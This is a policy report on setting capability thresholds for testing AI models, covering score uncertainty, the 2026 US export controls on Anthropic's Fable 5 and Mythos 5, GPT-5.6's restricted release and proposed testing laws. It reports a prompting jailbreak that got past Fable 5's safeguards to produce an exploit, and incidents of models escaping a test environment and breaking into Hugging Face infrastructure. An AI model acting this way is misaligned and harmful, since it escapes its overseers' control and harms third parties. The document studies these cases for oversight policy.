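The specialist is the most worrying model for cybersecurity, but the two rules that are easiest for lawmakers and industry bodies to apply would not require testing it. Exempting the generalist under the hacking rules is reasonable only if hacking is the only concern. Its broad abilities might include biology, which nobody has tested in this example, so there is good reason to keep a broad rule alongside the specific ones. Whether to test the follower is harder to decide because it depends on how much the existence of a free equivalent should count.

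Any rule will cover some models unnecessarily and miss some dangerous ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest that technically knowledgeable regulators could quickly exempt models that don't need testing. This prevents unnecessary tests, but it doesn't help regulators find dangerous models that the rule missed.

### Allowing for error in the score

The verdicts in the table also assume the scores are exact. CAISI put Claude Opus 4.6 at 999 points on its overall scale, with a 95% interval of 27 points either way. Suppose a government had set a fixed line at 1020 on that scale. If the errors follow a bell curve, 95% of them fall within 1.96 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 27 / 1.96, or about 13.8 points. The line is 21 points, or 1.52 standard deviations, above the score, so the chance that the true score is above the line is about 6%.

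That calculation covers only the random error in the test. If the testers' budget and agent software were too limited, and better elicitation would have added 50 points, the best estimate becomes 1049 and the chance that the true score is above the line rises from 6% to 98%. Fifty points is a small gain. It would raise the success rate on a task from 50% to 57%, and UK AISI's illustration of the effect of token budgets suggests that about two and a half times as many tokens might be enough. The published interval would not reflect this error, because repeating a test with the same inadequate set-up produces the same shortfall each time.

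Suppose testers spend extra effort on a few models and find that their usual test understates ability by 40 points on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Combining that deviation with the random error gives a total standard deviation of √(13.8² + 20²), or about 24 points. The corrected estimate for Opus 4.6 is 1039, and the chance that its true score is above 1020 is about 78%.

If missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as examining a safe one, officials should look more closely at any model with more than a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of being above the line. On a bell curve, that means any model whose corrected score is no more than 1.645 standard deviations below the line, which here is 40 points. The average shortfall adds another 40, so a measured score of 940 or more should prompt further work. This creates a warning band from 940 to 1020.

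Models that score inside the band can be treated less strictly than models above it. Testers could rerun the test with a larger token budget and better agent software, and order the full examination only if the new score crosses the threshold. Developers might then aim for a score just below 940 instead of just below 1020. Occasional random checks on models below the band would make that riskier.

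The American frontier has recently advanced about 54 points a month, so 80 points is about six weeks of progress. The band would therefore include some models safely below the threshold. Testers could narrow the band by improving their standard test, since most of the band's width comes from that test's shortfall.

A marginal-risk rule has more error because it compares two models. Opus 4.6 is 199 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, with a 95% interval of about 39 points either way if their errors are independent. Poor elicitation can also lead testers to underestimate the new model, which may then escape examination, or to underestimate the freely available one, which makes every new model look like a bigger advance than it is.

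### Whether the line should rise

The follower in the example shows why the threshold is hard to choose. If it rises with the best free model, a dangerous ability stops triggering tests once someone publishes a model that has it. But if it stays fixed, every new model will eventually exceed it.

CAISI's figures suggest that within about a year, a test designed for a few exceptional models would apply to ordinary ones. The American frontier passed 1020 points between February and April 2026, and Chinese models with an eight-month lag would pass it before the end of the year. GPT-5.4 mini was also only about eight or nine months behind the frontier when OpenAI released it, so small, cheap models would soon pass it too.

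People who want the threshold to rise can argue that testing the follower achieves little, because a foreign model with the same hacking ability is already free to download and officials can study that one. Delaying the follower would mainly hurt its developer and its honest customers. Skilled testers are also scarce, so testing an ordinary model leaves them less time for one that might do something new.

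Defenders of a fixed threshold can reply that "freely available" is a matter of degree. A free model may need 64 expensive chips and an expert to run it, while a later model with the same ability might be available to anyone with a credit card. The later model's developer can also still add safeguards, which nobody can add to every copy of a published model. Testing the later model might therefore do some good even if the ability is no longer rare.

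They can also object to the incentives that a rising threshold creates. A company that publishes a model's weights exempts its competitors' models at the same level of capability, and perhaps its own next closed model. A foreign government could weaken American testing by encouraging its companies to publish more. The first developer to release a dangerous ability would face the full examination if its country required one, but everyone who copied the ability would be exempt.

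The other side is partly right. Publishing a model's weights changes the danger, whatever the publisher's motive, and a rule that ignores this will spend money on tests that protect nobody. The comparison with lead in toys fails here because a regulator can recall toys from shops but not weights from thousands of private computers. Once an ability is public, patching software and training hospital staff may protect people better than testing another model. NTIA similarly notes that restricting physical materials may work better against biological and chemical threats than restricting weights.

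That argument justifies spending less on testing the follower, but not ignoring it. A fixed threshold also doesn't have to mean an expensive test for everyone. Once an ability is common, testers know it well and can automate much of the work. Most developers of large models can easily afford the cost of about $10,000 calculated earlier for a set of 100 hacking tasks. The greater danger is that testing becomes a formality. Brundage and colleagues warn that a threshold that creates a lot of demand for audits can encourage auditors to rush out poor ones.

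The government can also raise the threshold if defenders fix the kinds of flaws that models at 1020 points can exploit, because those models then become less dangerous. This is a better reason than the existence of a free model at 1020, which isn't evidence that the danger has fallen. EU law doesn't distinguish between the two reasons. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the European Commission says it does not regard this as a fixed level. The comparison includes closed models as well as free ones, so the EU's threshold can rise past a dangerous ability before anyone has published a free model that has it.

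### Combining a fixed level with a relative screen

A government can avoid most of this dilemma by using the fixed danger level to decide whether a model needs any outside test, and the gap between the model and free ones to decide how thorough the test should be.

Officials first need a quick way to identify models that may need testing. Compute alone would miss specialized models and those that match earlier models with less compute, so meeting any one of several conditions should be enough to qualify. These might include using more than 10^25 operations in training, having special training in hacking or biology, or scoring at least 940 on a short automated hacking test. Developers would run the automated test themselves, with outside checks, as in Anthropic's two-stage proposal.

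Under this scheme, the three invented models would be tested differently. The generalist qualifies because of its compute, and its hacking score of 950 is in the warning band, so testers would rerun the hacking test with more effort and run a short biology test. The specialist is above the danger level and 150 points above the best free model, so it would get the full examination. The follower is above the danger level but no better than the free model, so it would get a shorter test of what is different about it, such as its price, ease of use and safeguards.

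The scheme needs a safeguard against capabilities that grow in small steps. Officials could measure the gap from the last model that received a full examination, rather than from the newest free model. If each release scores 60 points above the one before and the margin is 100, the second release after an examination is 120 points ahead and gets a full examination. Officials would then examine every second release, whereas they would examine none if they measured from the newest free model.

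A relative discount makes no sense for some abilities. If a model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, the possible harm is so great that even a model that made this slightly easier or cheaper could add an unacceptable risk. For such abilities, a government could require the full examination for every model above a fixed level, however many others had already reached it. The number of examinations might then grow without limit, so the government would want to set the level high and use this rule for very few abilities.

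Officials need to be able to replace the measure as well as the number. Bommasani and colleagues recommend this because the best metric for AI may change. A legislature could write the kinds of harm and the review process into law, and leave the tests, the danger level and the margin to an agency that publishes its reasons for each change. Publishing the reasons would make it harder for the agency to raise the threshold simply because a favoured company was about to cross it.

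## How the United States acted on capability findings in 2026

In June 2026 the US government decided to give special treatment to AI models that reached a fixed level of hacking ability, and gave its agencies until August to set that level. Before they had set it, officials restricted new models from two companies. The table compares those cases with Anthropic's own decision in April to limit a model.

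| | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Finding | Much better at hacking than earlier models | A way around Fable 5's safeguards | "Mythos-like" hacking ability |
| Who decided | Anthropic | Commerce Department | OpenAI, at the White House's request |
| Legal authority | None needed | Export control law | None cited |
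| Measure | Access for selected partners only | A licence for any foreign user, which led Anthropic to shut off both models | Access for about 20 approved companies |
| How it ended | Anthropic released Fable 5, with stronger safeguards, in June | Commerce lifted the controls after 18 days | General release 13 days later |

### From Mythos Preview to an executive order

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. CAISI's later ExploitBench scores support the company's view that the model was unusual. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), by late April the company was working with the White House, the Treasury, Commerce and the security agencies on how the government should handle such models.

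The administration was divided over how strict to be. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that infighting delayed an executive order for weeks. Earlier drafts asked developers for 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Newsday (2026) reports that President Trump postponed a ceremony for a similar policy in May because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead. He signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), less than two weeks later, on 2 June.

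The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified test of hacking ability. The score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model" was due by the same deadline. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether a model was covered and, if it was, give the government access to it for up to 30 days. Officials would then help the developer choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

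Under the executive order, the 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, although some news reports describe them as coming before public release. If a developer planned to give a model to banks on 1 September and to everyone on 1 October, the government's access could begin on 2 August. The order sets 30 days as a maximum and sets no minimum. Theo Bearman of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wants agencies to be able to use the whole period, because outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time companies gave them. Rosen and O'Brien collected this and other comments from the institute's staff in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*.

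Bearman also objects that the threshold depends only on hacking, so the government could fail to notice a model with dangerous biological abilities. Joe O'Brien points out that companies use their strongest models internally long before they release them, and may never release some. A process that begins shortly before release would miss those models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that developers can decline to take part and that the order relies on money Congress has already appropriated.

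The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or clearance before release. Officials therefore cannot use that section as the legal basis for a licence, but they keep their powers under other laws, and Commerce used one of those powers ten days later.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including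 partners who were using Mythos 5 to secure their own software.

The letter followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards through prompting. According to Anthropic, the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, and all eight could do it.

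Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the flaws minor and already known. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports of a more serious worry, that the bypass gave access to the model's full ability to find unknown flaws and write working exploits. Both descriptions could be accurate, because the researchers may have demonstrated something trivial while officials feared what else the same method would allow.

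With a capability baseline, government testers could have given the code from the demonstration to a few reference models and seen within days whether Fable 5 had done anything new. The only detailed comparison came from Anthropic, the company under investigation, which had a strong incentive to find its model unexceptional. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the demonstrated ability posed almost no marginal risk.

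The baseline could not have shown how much more the bypass would unlock, because that depends on the safeguards. Anthropic said that testers, including the US government and UK AISI, had spent thousands of hours testing Fable 5's safeguards before release without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. But it expected someone to find one eventually.

Anthropic has since proposed scoring each jailbreak on four criteria: how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes, and how easily others could discover it. It is developing the scheme with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Scoring the first criterion requires something like a capability baseline, since testers must know what existing tools can do. Governments had no agreed standard of this kind in June,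 as Anthropic noted, so officials had to decide case by case whether a jailbreak was serious enough to act on.

### Who decided, and under what law

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, defended it at a House hearing in July. The Wall Street Journal had reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House beforehand. Kessler would not confirm or deny this, but said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026). When a member asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said this was CAISI's job. He also said other departments had not reviewed the decision together, and that the law did not require them to.

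Transformer instead describes a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including David Sacks, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, but its results apparently had little effect on the decision. Anthropic's account makes Kessler's explanation harder to accept. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI held that view on 12 June, its assessment is unlikely to have been the reason for the controls. However, this is Anthropic's summary, and CAISI may have reached that view only afterwards.

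The letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Commerce has often sent such letters to American companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented. It also notes speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply chain risk in February.

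The Commerce Department cited two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The regulation is a poor fit because the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce said in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export, as long as the customer receives no underlying technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that the same reasoning applies to Fable 5, since its users see only its replies,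 not its weights.

Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can use those replies to distill the model. The essay responds that export rules on releases to foreigners in the United States exempt compiled programs, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from them. By the same reasoning, it argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a reply a controlled release. That is a strong argument about the existing rules, but it doesn't show that distillation is harmless. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the directive, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

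Commerce first eased the controls on 26 June, when it let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. It withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In his letter, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but blocks harmless programming requests more often.

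No one can tell from these events whether the controls prevented an attack. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to harm, but the model had been available for only three days by then. Because of the controls, ordinary customers lost Fable 5 for more than two weeks, and defenders lost the model that Anthropic considered best at finding flaws.

### The delay and release of GPT-5.6

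The White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 before its release. Axios reported on 25 June that this was the first such request to an American AI company. Its source said the government intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards. Lutnick also wanted every relevant part of the government to have tested and approved the model.

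OpenAI agreed and began a preview on 26 June with around 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users and defenders. Sam Altman, its chief executive, did not object to extensive safety testing, but disliked the idea of the government choosing the customers.

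"Mythos-like" was an improvised baseline that used one well-known model as the reference point. Whether GPT-5.6 met that description depended on the test. On ExploitBench, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview while writing about a third as many tokens. But when OpenAI tested it on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and components of exploits without building a complete working attack. OpenAI therefore concluded that the model was below the "Critical" level for hacking in its own safety policy. With an agreed baseline, officials and OpenAI would have known in advance which test counted and how similar to Mythos a model could be before it raised concern.

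CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who said on 7 July that the administration had approved the release. OpenAI released the model broadly two days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). GPT-5.6 did not have to meet any public score, so outsiders can't tell whether the extra tests reassured officials or officials simply thought the preview had lasted long enough.

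A White House official denied that there had been any green light, saying that the government neither requires nor grants permission and that companies decide when to release their models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also called its limited release voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. That seems legally correct, since nobody has cited an order that bound OpenAI. But the request came less than two weeks after Commerce shut down a competitor's models. At the July hearing, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

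It is hard to know how much that threat influenced OpenAI. Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before the action against Anthropic. The threat will matter more to the next developer, which can expect export controls if it refuses a request but has no published threshold for predicting when a request will come. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could reduce this uncertainty with a public export rule that lists the technical features of concern and applies the same standard to every developer.

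### The unpublished framework and the White House Accord

On 3 August, the White House said it had finished the voluntary testing framework. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework met the order's deadline and that talks on next steps were under way. But *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House released neither the document nor the testing metrics and did not say when companies would start using the framework. CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

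The government has good reasons to keep the test questions secret, but less clear reasons to hide the rules on how long testers have, what happens after a model is designated, or how a developer can dispute the result. A developer may learn privately that its model is covered, but its competitors and America's allies may not know.

The next initiative was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September. It did not depend on a capability threshold. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls on their models, have an internal team check that those controls work, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee this work. The controls cover biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, so the Accord is broader than the June order. They are also meant to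 prevent models from breaking into systems by themselves, which several companies' models had done during tests.

Trump called the Accord morally binding and said companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Accord creates no legal requirements, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it doesn't name a common auditor or a single method of testing. Two auditors could therefore approve two companies' controls after very different tests, and neither report would show which company had the more dangerous model. But the companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards, which could eventually make the audits comparable.

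In October, Trump also announced a task force of senior officials to coordinate policy across agencies. It is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around early February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

The task force met the six companies on 3 December and set the first deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor, and announce how it will introduce controls on its models' behaviour. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines are for setting up oversight, and a company could meet all of them without any outsider measuring what its newest model can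 do.

In its most recent response to a capability finding, the government called for faster upgrades to digital infrastructure and did not restrict any model's release. On 2 December, the National Cyber Director's office, the NSA and CISA said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies and the companies assessed the discoveries together and concluded that they posed no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies want the upgrades because they expect criminals and hostile states to have similar AI abilities eventually, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

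The capability lag determines how long banks and telephone companies have to replace any vulnerable encryption, unless someone leaks the discoveries first. The agencies did not estimate the time available or name the affected systems. Naming the systems could help attackers, but an estimate would help companies decide how urgently to act.

### Who measures and who judges

CAISI did much of the testing but made none of these decisions. Transformer describes it as only peripherally involved in both the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, despite having some of the strongest technical staff in Washington. Neither agencies nor companies have to follow its advice. Transformer also notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published about GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. This is weak evidence about the quality of CAISI's work, because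 it may report its findings privately or in classified form, but it leaves the public with little to judge CAISI by.

The administration also made CAISI less visible. In May, the Commerce Department removed a description of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation. CAISI's reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July, so the June halt to its public assessments was either brief or did not apply to Chinese models. CAISI explained in detail how a Chinese model fell short, but the public learned its opinion of Fable 5, a model the government had shut down, through Anthropic.

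CAISI still helps write guidance. In October, it worked with the NSA and CISA on ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. But the June order gives CAISI no clear part in choosing the threshold. The order lists NIST, CAISI's parent agency, among those consulted on the overall process, but not among the bodies the NSA's director must consult when making the determination.

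The order doesn't make clear whether that determination means setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model exceeds it, or both. Rosen and O'Brien say that several agencies set the threshold and the NSA's director applies it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu reads the order as giving the director both jobs, and objects that no outsider with the right expertise could then catch a mistake. The objection still applies under Rosen and O'Brien's reading, because the threshold and the decisions about particular models are both secret.

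Liu proposes adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already do cybersecurity work for the government, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, which would partly answer Altman's complaint about the government picking customers.

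The centres would be more independent of the companies than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds the ones Liu names, and they may hesitate to tell an important client that its threshold is wrong. They would still be useful for finding technical errors, which they would have less reason to keep quiet about.

Adding an assessor also takes time and money. Liu considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and qualified staff. Time may be the tighter constraint, since an assessor who needed ten days with each model would use a third of the 30-day window. The centres could avoid most of that delay by checking the benchmark and the threshold before any model arrives, then reviewing only the results close to the threshold.

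## Designs for mandatory testing before release

Under the June order, a developer could decline a test without breaking any law. Over the next six months, companies, members of Congress and think tanks published designs for mandatory testing, none of which has become law. A strict mandate would have an outsider test each model before release, make the developer wait for the result, and let someone stop the release if the result was bad. Four of the seven designs compared here leave out at least one of these three rules.

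### The proposals and their status

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) came out on 2 June, the same day as the order. It proposes requiring the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes but not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

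In July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded body that polices American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies would at first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being deployed in the United States.

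Hassabis wanted the body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Three days after he published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one, developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations). The SEC would oversee it. According to Fortune (2026), no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to such bodies. The White House Accord in September instead left each company to hire its own auditor.

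Anthropic's position has changed several times. In June, Amodei compared AI models to aircraft and said the government should be able to block or reverse a release (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). Anthropic (2026) published a framework that month with options for doing this. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that, under the draft, private evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would examine companies periodically, and only a federal judge could suspend a model.

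*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines stronger legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. It would also limit how soon a new model could help build its successor, and let an agency hold back models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities. The proposal is a set of principles, which Anthropic has not turned into a bill.

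The bill furthest along in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It began as the section on frontier models in the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft they released in June. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows it pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have drafted a separate bill.

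In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that a model that fails its review should not be released to the public. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposes that government examiners supervise AI companies much as the Federal Reserve supervises large banks (*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*).

| Design | Who tests | Does release wait? | Who can block, and on what showing | Appeal | Internal use | Who pays |
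|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Until a legal deadline | Nobody | None needed | Periodic outside assessments | Congress |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Up to 30 days, at first voluntarily | The body, if a model fails (second phase only) | Not specified | Not covered | Mostly industry |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Registered private evaluators | No | A judge, at Commerce's request, for an imminent risk of mass casualties or huge damage | A court decides from the start | Covered | Developers |
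| Amodei's November outline | Agencies or licensed private testers | Yes, for an unstated time | An agency, for unacceptable risk or safeguards that lag behind ability | An administrative process | Covered | Not specified |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | No | The Commerce Secretary, for imminent catastrophic risk | Hearing, then federal court | Covered | Developers |
| Third Way | CAISI or licensed private verifiers | Yes, for an unstated time | The government or a verifier, if a model fails | Not specified, but blocks should be temporary | Oversight during development | Congress, or developers if verifiers test |
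| ARI's blueprint | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by verifiers | No fixed wait | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court, for imminent severe harm | Ordinary court appeals | Covered | Government, with developers paying verifiers through a common fund |

### A test without a veto, and a veto without a test

OpenAI's blueprint and the FRONTIER Act take nearly opposite approaches. If CAISI found that a new model could break into hospital networks and that its safeguards were easy to get around, under OpenAI's blueprint the public would learn this before release, but the company could still release the model. Its main reasons to hold back would be embarrassment and the risk of lawsuits.

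The FRONTIER Act includes a power to block models but does not require a test before release. The largest developers would each hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private auditor licensed by the government. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the IVO would assess the company's safety practices continuously and have access to its records at any time. If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. As Sexton objects, neither the bill nor the earlier draft requires anyone to decide whether to block a model before the public gets it. An IVO busy reviewing the company's incident procedures might not examine the hospital-hacking model until after its release.

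The standard for requiring a test matters as much as who applies it. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* bill (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If a model helped criminals carry out a thousand attacks that each did $2 million in damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come close to the limit.

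Anthropic's draft has similar figures and covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that this leaves out AI-powered fraud. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the figures came from California law, that it was probably time to revisit them, and that the government would keep its other powers. thezvi's blog post *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes the reply at length. The appeal to California law is weak, because California uses those figures to decide which risks companies must report on. Using them as a condition for stopping a model does much more harm, since officials may have to wait until a disaster is close.

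Amodei's November outline drops that condition. According to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed commentary, an agency would set capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. It could block any model that crossed a threshold without those safeguards, even if no disaster was imminent. This is much closer to the use of a baseline described in earlier sections. Cimino had said in October that Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new for Anthropic to know whether they could become legislation.

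### Models that never leave the company

A rule that applies only at release would not have covered one of the most serious incidents of 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal hacking evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The incident did not depend on customers having access to the models. The FRONTIER Act, ARI's blueprint and both of Anthropic's recent proposals would allow the government or a court to stop internal use. thezvi, who otherwise condemns Anthropic's draft, calls this power a big improvement on earlier rules, but notes that the Hugging Face incident would have fallen far below the draft's threshold for blocking.

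Examiners also need to know what is happening inside the company. ARI would require quarterly reports on how much AI research each developer has automated, including the share of computing power used by AI systems working on their own and the share of those systems' output that a human checks. Developers would have to report significant changes within four business days. Under OpenAI's blueprint, certified outsiders would periodically assess internal systems, separately from the CAISI test.

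Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model internally to help build future models, probably with exceptions for safety and security work. If a company finished a new model every four months, its newest model would be available for building future models half the time with a 60-day wait and a quarter of the time with a 90-day wait. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report. On the same four-month schedule, the model would be available almost 90% of the time, so the trial will provide little evidence about the drawbacks of the longer wait.

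Some lawmakers think these designs are too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei considers stopping development neither feasible nor desirable. A ban would still require tests to determine which systems were too powerful.

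### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers to test their most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", but does not make them wait for a regulator's approval before release. Under Article 55, the testing must include deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. Developers must also reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself and, since August 2026, can order its developer to restrict or withdraw it.

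OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the Commission's AI Office and to the public. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, whose full title adds the qualifier "If We're Lucky", contrasts this with recent assessments that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events.

Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which goes further than the Act. Those who follow it prepare a safety report on each model before releasing it and normally bring in independent evaluators. But they can skip the independent evaluation if the model is no riskier than a "safe reference model" that has already gone through the process. That comparison rests partly on whether the new model scores higher on quick benchmarks. European practice therefore already includes a small version of the relative discount discussed earlier, although each developer will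 usually compare a new model with its own older ones.

China comes closest to requiring a check before launch. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for services offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilize people. Formally this is a filing rather than an approval, but in practice companies wait for the internet regulator to accept it before launching.

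The check mainly examines what a chatbot says. The accompanying technical standard calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on subjects such as political content, discrimination and violations of privacy. The service must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse. A model could pass and still be excellent at breaking into networks. The measures also exempt systems that a company does not offer to the public in China, including those it uses only internally.

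American state laws require disclosure and audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the incident reporting deadline to 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Illinois' SB 315 takes effect at the same time. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, which begin in 2028. Companies replace their models every few months, so a model could be released and replaced between two audits.

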